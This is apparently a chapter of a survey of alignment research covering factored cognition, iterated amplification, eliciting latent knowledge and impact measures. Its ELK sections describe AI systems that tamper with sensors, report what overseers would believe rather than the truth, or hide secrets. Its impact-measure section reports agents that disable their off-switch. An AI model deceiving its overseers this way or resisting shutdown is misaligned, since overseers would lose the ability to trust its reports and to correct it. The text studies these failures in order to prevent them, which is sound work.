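In late 2018 Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI and similar organisations (Ought, 2018). In most sessions they answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and each person usually had 90 seconds for each part of the work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few.

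In a parallel experiment, people worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes and then left notes for the next person. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. This is weak evidence against splitting up tasks, because some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

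In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to split tasks and began asking them to split the evaluation of finished answers. *What we do and why* (2019) explains the change. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and there is little point in rebuilding answers from fragments if experts or models can already produce good ones. Splitting any interesting task had also required an enormous tree of subtasks. Finally, evaluation supplies a reward indicating how much worse one imperfect attempt is than another, while worked examples only show a model what to do.

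In the new experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about an album review while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each one, a different judge decided which expert to believe, following the same procedure. The format resembles debate, except that no judge sees the whole exchange.

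By October 2019 more than 60 people were spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments, but Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. The trees were still too large, and in an extreme case 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as participants competed, but most of the strategies they tried were too specific to album reviews. Staff therefore began designing strategies themselves and testing them on much smaller trees.

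### The results of January 2020

Ought (2020) reported one of these smaller tests. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A second expert picked quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim passed only if every step passed. Ought analysed 49 such arguments and 2,722 judgements.

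Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level argument, the combined judgements were right 69% of the time, accepting one of the 25 false claims and 10 of the 24 true ones. But Ought chose the cut-offs for combining judgements after seeing the data, and choosing them the same way raised accuracy to 55% even for claims with no argument. Three other cut-offs gave between 55% and 67% for the full arguments, and Ought called the method brittle.

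One-level arguments, with quotations but no subclaims, reached 65%, and Ought could not tell whether the second level made a real difference. This was the most important comparison in the experiment, because amplification depends on deeper splitting achieving what shallow splitting can't. Ought suggested that one and two levels may be too close together to show an effect.

The mistakes show how hard it can be to convey context in a short argument. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Hints about their real age were scattered through the review and were hard to fit into a 200-character rebuttal. Ought expected larger arguments to help with such cases.

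### From experiments to a product

No larger test followed that one. Ought ended its evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, which began as a forecasting tool. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) still listed factored cognition among "yet unproven approaches". Ought wanted to make good reasoning abundant, which it thought would require machine learning because human work was too expensive. It also saw forecasting as a testing ground for safely delegating thinking to AI. These are reasons to automate the work, but they don't show whether splitting it into parts succeeds.

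Elicit became a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. Ought presented it as a continuation of the same research, a system built from steps that people can understand and supervise rather than one trained only on its final results. In August 2022, when about 10,000 people were using Elicit each month, Ought gave its reasons for building a product. Its approach needed users who cared about good reasoning and had hard problems, a product gave faster feedback, and the team liked building things. Ought also hoped that if a safer design proved competitive, other developers would copy it out of self-interest. Elicit later became an independent company and raised $9 million in venture funding, according to Ought's *Updates*.

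The popularity of a research assistant that splits tasks into parts is some evidence that splitting can be useful. But its users can check its answers against the papers, so its success is little evidence that splitting works on tasks nobody can check.

### Summarising whole books

The largest test of recursive splitting came from OpenAI, where Christiano helped manage the team. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, had a program cut each book into short passages. A version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two attempts. They compared each summary only with the text it was made from, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting the same feedback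 from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as did some human-written ones. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

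The experiments exposed problems with both assumptions. The model reported a marriage proposal in a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* where someone asks for a character's hand, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that the invitation was to dance. Wu and colleagues also expected the method to miss clues in a mystery that become important only later, and feelings that build up through details too small for any chapter summary. Errors also accumulated, since whole-book summaries scored much lower than the individual steps that produced them. A model trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as one trained on the whole book, even though training on the upper levels of the tree should have helped.

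Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task, but they never trained a model to go straight from book to summary, which is the step that makes amplification iterative. They had little to gain from that training, because GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time and most of the computation went into the lowest level. Current models can read a whole book at once, which removes the reading limit but also much of the reason for splitting this particular task.

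### Is current training already amplification?

Several common practices resemble parts of iterated amplification. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, agents hand subtasks to other copies of the same model, and developers train models on outputs that earlier models produced with extra time or help. In each case, the extra work yields a better answer than the model's first guess, and training on such answers builds the improvement into the next model. By this description, amplification is widely used, and its basic premise, that a model can do better with more steps or more copies than in a single quick attempt, has held up well.

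The main objection concerns where the standard for a good answer comes from. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 learned through reinforcement learning from a checker that verified its solutions. AlphaZero also has an outside score of this kind, but amplification does not. An agent that delegates subtasks also chooses how to split the task without a person endorsing the split, and delegation alone does not train a model.

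This objection seems decisive for safety. Ought argued in 2022 that developers cannot tell from a score for the final result whether a model has the right intentions or is faking them during training. It proposed building systems from parts that developers do not train jointly on that score. Current practice has largely kept the part of amplification that improves performance and dropped the human control over each step, which was supposed to make the result trustworthy. The success of reasoning models is therefore not evidence for the safety claim.

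Restoring that control would not be enough if harmless subtasks can combine into harmful behaviour. Mai and colleagues give the example of an AI agent booking a restaurant for a group. Asking each guest for preferences, finding a place that suits everyone and reserving a table are all harmless subtasks, but an agent that combines them badly could reserve a table at every restaurant that anyone mentioned. Mai and colleagues propose that a reasoning model should split up the task, while an AI of human-level ability, kept up to date with human values, solves and judges the parts. They write that it is an open empirical question whether good behaviour on the parts carries over to the whole, and they report no experiments on it.

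### Whether faults grow from round to round

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested part of the other assumption in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (May 2026). They gave language models a trait, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or a tendency to give harmful advice, and then repeatedly trained models on the outputs of their predecessors.

When a fresh copy of the original model learned by imitating its predecessor's answers, the trait usually faded or stayed level, in some runs for 20 rounds. In a version that used free-form documents, it grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was also sensitive to small changes. In one setting, the optimistic trait became stronger when introduced with 24 examples but almost disappeared with 26. Where traits did grow, the writing tended to become incoherent, and one model eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

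Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, gave a different result. Traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model, always to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. The growth mostly vanished when each round restarted from the original model.

This is mildly encouraging for amplification by imitation, the version that Christiano and colleagues tested. But they expected many important applications to use the team's judgements as a reward instead, which is closer to the setting where traits grew. Even a trait that only persists is a problem if the first model has a fault. The experiment by Roe and colleagues also had no person splitting tasks. Its traits were visible in ordinary answers, so it does not cover a model that conceals its aims.

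### Levels of testing

The 2018 experiments took the full cycle to level 3, a toy setting, and it has not clearly gone further. In 2021, Wu and colleagues trained a language model with a reduced version, which brought that version to level 5. The procedure would be at level 6 if today's reasoning models counted as amplification, but counting them means dropping the person who sets the standard from the procedure.

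The safety claim is at level 2. Ought tested whether judges with little context can catch a misleading expert, and Roe and colleagues tested whether traits grow over repeated training, but neither ran the cycle itself. When Ought began, no language model could split questions well enough to take part. When Ought tried using GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the system answered about 30% of a set of multi-part web questions. Today's agents routinely split tasks, so a shortage of capable models no longer explains why the claim remains at level 2.

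## Eliciting latent knowledge

Debate and iterated amplification both try to help human overseers understand more. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) argued that this might not be enough even if both methods worked perfectly, because a trained model could still have information that its overseers never learn. The paper, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano had founded that year, asked how to train a model to report such information honestly. Researchers call this problem ELK.

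### The guarded diamond

In the report's example, an AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Most of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge only the predicted footage.

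The search may therefore choose a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a false picture of it. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict that footage correctly. In this sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, although the footage doesn't reveal it.

An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply correct answers for simple scenes and hope that the reporter's answers remain truthful in complicated ones. But training could produce either of two reporters. The **direct translator** converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The **human simulator**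 answers with what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Yes | Yes |
| A thief tampers with the camera clumsily, and people notice | No | No |
| A thief tampers with the camera in a way no person could notice | No | Yes |

Training examples can come only from the first two rows, because nobody can label the third correctly. The two reporters give identical answers on those rows, so they get identical scores and training does not favor the honest one. If the people labelling the examples make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces them.

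### Looking for counterexamples

ARC looked for a solution by playing a game on paper. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. If the situation is possible, however unlikely, the strategy fails and the builder has to propose another.

The report goes through several rounds. The builder first suggests having a person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws, and the operator exploits one that an observer misses because they thought of only a few others. A reporter that imitates this observer would now give wrong answers in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more careful observer who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter passes training but fails when the AI exploits a fact about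 transistors that no human knows.

The builder's next idea is to use AI assistants, trained by debate or amplification, to teach people what the predictor has learned. The breaker answers that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than anything resembling science. Assistants able to explain everything the predictor has learned might need far more compute to train than the predictor, and ARC wanted a solution that needed only a little extra. If people instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching an AI's concepts to human ones **ontology identification**, and considered it the crucial part of ELK.

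ARC deliberately put off experiments until it had a strategy that seemed to work on paper, because a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving too little time to find another. Simple imaginary cases were also quicker to work through than real models. ARC was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would have made significant progress, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

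In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then published new counterexamples to the main families of entries. Most submissions explored approaches it had already considered.

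One prize-winning idea was to penalise abrupt changes of answer. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera in a series of thefts, twice as fast each time, until the screen goes up between two frames and becomes invisible. The direct translator says "stolen" every time, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" hardly changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator would also change its answers abruptly.

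This method finds weaknesses with little effort, but it can't show how often they would matter. ARC said it was unclear whether its counterexample to another family of entries was computationally feasible, and expected that in practice the system would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. An experiment could measure how often each happens. That measurement is irrelevant under a worst-case standard, so strategies that might have worked most of the time could not advance from the contest to a test.

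### Reading the truth from activations

Other researchers had begun experimenting with real language models by the end of 2022. They mostly used probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) aimed to train a probe without human answers, so that it would have no human labels to copy. The method, **contrast-consistent search**, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". It then looks for a direction in the model's activations that classifies one statement as true and the other as false, so that their probabilities of being true add up to about one.

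Truth has this property, but so do a typical person's beliefs, which a human simulator would report. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies a related weakness. After removing the difference in wording between the two statements, the method implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is the knowledge the researchers want.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built **quirky models**, which answer wrongly under a known condition. The models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice but make a systematic mistake when it mentions Bob, such as accepting a sum only when its first digit is one too high. The team made 96 quirky models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

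The probes were trained on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested on hard questions with Bob. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, which closes about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. Contrast-consistent search closed 54% of the gap when trained on the same easy questions, but only 15% when trained as its designers had intended, on all the questions without labels. A separate detector of unusual patterns in the activations distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

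From Alice's examples, the probes could have learned to report either what is true or what the model is about to say. Encouragingly, probes on the middle layers mostly learned to report what is true. Some probes on later layers learned to report what the model was about to say, so a mild version of the failure that ARC had described does occur in practice. But the test conditions favored the probes, because the researchers wrote Bob's mistakes as simple rules, the questions involved only familiar concepts, and training gave the models no incentive to hide anything from a probe.

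*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) resembled the vault example more closely. Models learned from several measurements of an outcome, and the methods under test had to predict the outcome itself after seeing only examples where the measurements were right. Mallen and colleagues objected that nobody had trained these models to know the true answer, so a failure might only mean that the model didn't know it. Roger and colleagues also didn't train an AI that chooses its own actions, which they left for later work. The danger in the vault example comes from such an AI, which searches for plans that look good on camera. Roger and colleagues thought much of the remaining work was possible with the AI of 2023.

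### Models with secrets

In 2025 researchers turned to models that refuse to disclose something. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) used the game Taboo, in which a model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. In October, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) extended this to three kinds of secret: a Taboo word, the user's gender, and an encoded instruction that the model follows but won't reveal. A smaller model, acting as auditor, had to guess the secret with the help of various techniques.

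The best technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, which does not require looking inside the model. With this technique and a variant in which the model completes the user's message, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time in the gender and instruction settings. Methods that read activations helped less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo word until the researchers combined techniques, for example by asking for the word in another language.

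In an earlier draft, reading activations had seemed very effective on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues traced this to the training data, so much of which was about the secret that the activations were biased towards it. The advantage disappeared when they mixed in unrelated conversations. Secrets that researchers plant can be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. The 90% result also depends on the model hiding its secret only shallowly, since a model that kept its secrets more robustly might not complete the sentence truthfully.

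*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that already withhold information on politically sensitive subjects, such as the treatment of Falun Gong detainees, rather than models with planted secrets. This is more realistic, although people can still look up the facts without the model.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. An **activation oracle** starts as a copy of the model it will examine. It then trains on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement is true, and exercises in predicting nearby text. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only 10 hours on one high-end chip.

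On Taboo, the oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method using the model's internals. On the encoded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. On two of the three secrets, it matched or beat the best text-only methods. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from prompts containing only a person's name. It correctly named attributes such as favourite food about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and don't indicate when they are unsure.

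An activation oracle is very similar to the reporter of 2021. Both learn from questions people can answer, in the hope that they will be accurate on questions people can't. An oracle can also take a similar shortcut. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how it can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from the text alone. The equivalent in the vault would be to reconstruct the footage and answer from that. The test with invented people is a partial check, because their attributes never appear in the prompt. Oracles score low on it, which suggests that they recover only a little of the information a model holds beyond the text.

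### The impossibility result

Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned ARC's argument about the two reporters into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026). They represent the world as a causal diagram of variables, some of which the developers can't observe. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most likely, and an AI "robustly capable" if it makes the best possible choices under every change to its environment.

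The first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that an AI could learn to predict. In that case, every robustly capable AI will simulate the evaluator rather than answer honestly. The second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make one in some situation outside it. If the training method does not favor any AI over others that are equally capable in the training situations, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

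Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns from an engineer's verdicts to say whether computer code is correct. Even if every verdict is right, the rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" fit the training data equally well. The two rules give different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside ontology identification, the part of the problem ARC thought hardest. They find that honesty isn't guaranteed even in this easier case. Their theorems cover only questions about a variable's value, and most of the background results apply to settings where the AI's answer doesn't change the world.

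The title is much stronger than the second theorem, which shows that training may go wrong but not how often. The theorem rules out a guarantee of success, which hardly any machine learning method has. It also applies only to training that doesn't favour any of the equally capable AIs it could produce, and real training always favours some, because networks learn some solutions more readily than others. Experiments are needed to test whether networks favour honest reporters, and the middle-layer probes of Mallen and colleagues are weak evidence that they sometimes do. The theorem also doesn't rule out feedback based on a model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues recommend as future work.

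### An easier problem with the same name

The experiments test an easier problem than the one ARC described. ARC wanted a training strategy that would work however a model represented the world. Mallen and colleagues describe ELK as the search for patterns in activations that robustly track the truth, and a method can do that well on one model and badly on the next. Their version is a reasonable engineering goal, and the experiments have made progress on it. But no number of successes on particular models could establish that a method works for every way a model might represent the world, and a single realistic failure would be evidence that it doesn't.

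More seriously, none of these experiments includes ontology identification. People can describe a secret word, a user's gender or a wrong sum, and the researchers knew the answer in each case because they needed it to score the results. In the vault scenario, the decisive fact may involve physics that nobody understands.

Researchers could get closer with the sandwiching design. Labellers who have never heard of some physical effect would train the reporter on cases they understand, and experts would then check its answers on cases where the effect matters. A human simulator trained this way would repeat the labellers' misunderstanding. Current models know plenty of science that most people don't, so this experiment doesn't require better AI.

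### ARC turns to rare failures

ARC meanwhile pursued theory. The camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there, and a method that could identify this explanation could also flag any case in which the camera shows a diamond for some other reason. Christiano called this mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. It requires a precise notion of an explanation, and ARC looked for one in **heuristic arguments**, which are reasoned estimates that fall short of proof and treat two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

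An example adapted from the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) shows how this differs from sampling. The task is to find how many numbers from 1 to 100 have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three). Suppose someone checks ten numbers at random and finds that three qualify.

- **Sampling** assumes that the other 90 resemble the ten, and estimates 30.
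- **A mechanistic estimate** starts from an argument that even and odd are about equally common and that one number's result reveals nothing about another's. It counts the three known cases and half of the remaining 90, and estimates 48.

The right answer is 49. The argument would have failed if all the numbers had been perfect squares, because squaring a number doubles its count of prime factors, so every one would have qualified. ARC is betting that whenever a heuristic estimate fails badly, there is a reason of this kind, and that someone can correct the estimate by adding the reason to it.

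ARC's 2025 **matching sampling principle** applies this to neural networks. The principle is the conjecture that for every type of network and every level of precision, some mechanistic estimate does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. The estimate comes from analysing the network's weights, without assuming that the network behaves similarly on tried and untried inputs, which would be false for a model that behaves well only when tested.

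*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) supports the principle for a simple kind of network with random weights. The method describes the distribution of the network's inputs by its averages, its correlations and a few measures of how far it departs from a bell curve, then calculates how each layer changes this description. In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions were around 1,000 times as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as accurate with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

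The method did especially well on rare events, which matter most for safety. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of roughly one in 570,000 to within 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

Developers currently look for rare failures by red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave. If a model did harm only when given a password too long to guess, red-teamers would find nothing, but analysing the model's mechanism might still reveal the dangerous behaviour and give an estimate of its probability. However, red-teaming produces concrete failures that developers can study, and it works on today's models, whereas the method of Wu and colleagues has good guarantees only for untrained networks.

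In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which invited outsiders to improve ARC's algorithms for random networks. Anyone can check an algorithm by comparing its estimates with the true values, whereas the 2022 contest asked for arguments that ARC's researchers then judged.

Getting from there to a safe AI system would take several more steps. *A Mike's-Eye View*, by the ARC researcher Mike Winer, sets out the plan: watch a model during training, record each structure as it forms, use those records to improve the estimate, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe and train the model to lower it. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and has spent very little time on what should count as good behaviour. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part closest to ELK, is mostly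 on hold because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

### Christiano's return and his critics

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If that happens, developers would have months or years to find new methods in the middle of a crisis, so he wants some of the thinking done beforehand.

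He describes the work as two bets. One is that every behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks is less likely than not. Overall he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the bet is wrong, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. That is unusually soon for a theoretical agenda, and it makes the work easier for a funder to judge than the worst-case search of 2021.

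Critics of the agenda include the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, who wrote a series of posts about its obstacles. One reader of Christiano's post objected that alignment depends on what people want and on the situation, so even a complete explanation of a model's computation wouldn't show which outcomes matter. ARC's plan does need someone to specify which outcomes matter, and Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.

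In replies to readers, Christiano says he doesn't expect the estimator ever to output "the model is trying to take over". Instead, developers would ask it how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong, and the number would jump when a takeover began. He concedes that this fails if the AI takes over in a way that an investigation would miss. This is the original problem again, as in the third row of the diamond table, with an investigator in place of the camera. A good estimator would make the gap smaller, but ARC would still need a way to ask about the diamond itself rather than about what people would conclude. Christiano also says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

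### Levels of testing

The winning strategies in ARC's contest were at level 1 when they won, meaning they had only been stated. ARC's current plan is at level 2, because Wu and colleagues tested one of its premises on random networks. They also ran its final step at level 3 by training a tiny network to imitate a random one, using calculated estimates instead of samples. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

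Probes are at level 4 because researchers have run them on existing language models. Activation oracles are at level 5 because the method trains a language model to act as the reporter, but these experiments didn't use the oracle's answers to train or control the model it examined. The safety claim, that a reporter stays honest about things no person can check, is at level 2. Mallen and colleagues tested whether probes carry over from easy questions to hard ones and from truthful answers to untruthful ones, but nobody has yet run the equivalent test with concepts that the labellers lack.

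## Impact measures

If eliciting latent knowledge worked, overseers would find out when an AI's plan was bad. The purpose of an impact measure is to limit the damage when they don't. It is a formula for how much an agent's actions change the world. Developers multiply the result by some weight and subtract it from the reward for the task, so that large changes are worthwhile only when the task really needs them. (Quantilizers, a later case, limit how hard an agent optimises instead.)

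*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts two side effects. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking them. An agent crossing a room saves only a moment by breaking a vase in its path, so the penalty should outweigh the gain.

Designers can usually say what they want done, but they can't list everything they want left alone. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) adds that mistakes in a goal are easier to fix than their consequences. Designers can correct a factory robot's goal after it misbehaves, but that helps little if the robot has already wrecked the equipment. At best, an impact penalty keeps the corrected goal achievable, and the designers still have to make the correction themselves.

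### Two ways to measure a change

The simplest measure is whether the agent can still undo what it did. But the agent can't undo breaking one vase any more than it can undo breaking a hundred, so both get the maximum penalty, and after the first vase it gets no further penalty for breaking more.

**Relative reachability**, which Krakovna and colleagues developed at DeepMind, avoids this problem. For every possible state, it compares how easily the agent can reach that state now with how easily it could have reached it from a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. Each further broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty grows.

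Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. In **attainable utility preservation**, the designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with its task, and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

reward for action *a* = R(*a*) − λ × (1/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(*a*) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

R is the task reward, N is the number of auxiliary goals, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Qᵢ(*a*) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that goal, with later reward counting for less. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses this form. The 2019 version scales the sum differently.

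Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel, and it will knock over a vase if it takes the short route. The invented numbers below show how well it could do on three auxiliary goals after each choice.

| | Do nothing | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Goal 1: stand by the window | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Goal 2: keep a vase on the table | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Goal 3: stack parcels | 5 | 6 | 7 |
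| Average change from doing nothing | 0 | 3 | 1 |

When λ is 1, the short route is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the long route is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so the robot takes the long route. If λ is below 0.5, the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase. If λ is above 9, even the long route is worth less than staying put, so the robot never moves.

The example is too easy because one of these goals mentions a vase. *Conservative Agency* makes the surprising claim that random goals work too. A random goal assigns some value to states with an intact vase and to states without one, so breaking the vase changes how well the agent can achieve many such goals.

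The long route is also penalised because it makes the robot better at stacking parcels. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses to cover cases such as an agent disabling its off-switch. Disabling the switch makes the agent better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. But, as Krakovna and colleagues note, penalising gains also penalises changes that people would welcome.

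### Choosing the baseline

Both measures depend on what the agent's effects are compared with, and a poor choice creates new bad incentives.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent prevents changes that have nothing to do with it. In a conveyor-belt restaurant, it removes a dish so that a customer can't eat it. |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work. It earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks, as it would have done anyway. |
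| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent pays nothing for harm that doing nothing would also cause. On a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car costs nothing. |

The problem in the second row is called **offsetting**. Once the vase is safe, the world differs from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty for that difference at every step until the vase is broken.

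The third baseline, stepwise inaction, removes this incentive because the agent is penalized for each action only once. However, it needs an extra calculation to catch delayed effects. When a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. The agent therefore has to predict what would happen over the following steps with and without its action. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a worse failure in driving, where an agent may rate taking its hands off the wheel as the least disruptive choice.

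### Grid-world experiments

Krakovna and colleagues compared combinations of baselines and measures in grid worlds, using an agent that learned over 10,000 episodes. In one world, a box blocked the way to the goal, and taking the shortest path pushed it into a corner, where it got stuck. The simple "can it be undone" measure failed with every baseline because the agent could not exactly reverse the push on the safe path either. With relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the safe path. In the restaurant and vase worlds, stepwise inaction was the only baseline that worked with every measure.

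An agent with no penalty did well in those last two worlds, scoring 0.8 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. So those worlds test whether a penalty causes harm, not whether it prevents harm. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on what the designers really wanted. Designers of a real system would not have that score, and if they did, they could train the agent on it.

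In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested their method in five grid worlds, each with a side effect that the reward ignored, such as bumping into a person or disabling the off-switch. With 30 random auxiliary goals, the full method behaved as intended in all five worlds, while an ordinary learning agent failed in three. Five random goals were enough in the world with the box. But the successful agent had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead, and a version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch.

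### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley, then at the Partnership on AI, built SafeLife because they worried that methods tuned on tiny hand-made worlds would not work elsewhere. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells. Green patterns nearby earn it no points and are easy to disrupt. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have looked without the agent.

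SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grid worlds, so Turner and colleagues had to replace exact tables with neural networks. They first had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps, then trained a network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which became the only auxiliary goal. They trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how well the agent could pursue that goal before they began training with the penalty.

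| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The last row is the most impressive, because a cruder penalty on every changed cell usually left the agent with no reward in that task. In two of the other tasks, though, the cruder penalty prevented more side effects. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, and side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew. Extra auxiliary goals had helped in the grid worlds, but using four or eight here gave surprisingly poor results, and nobody could explain why.

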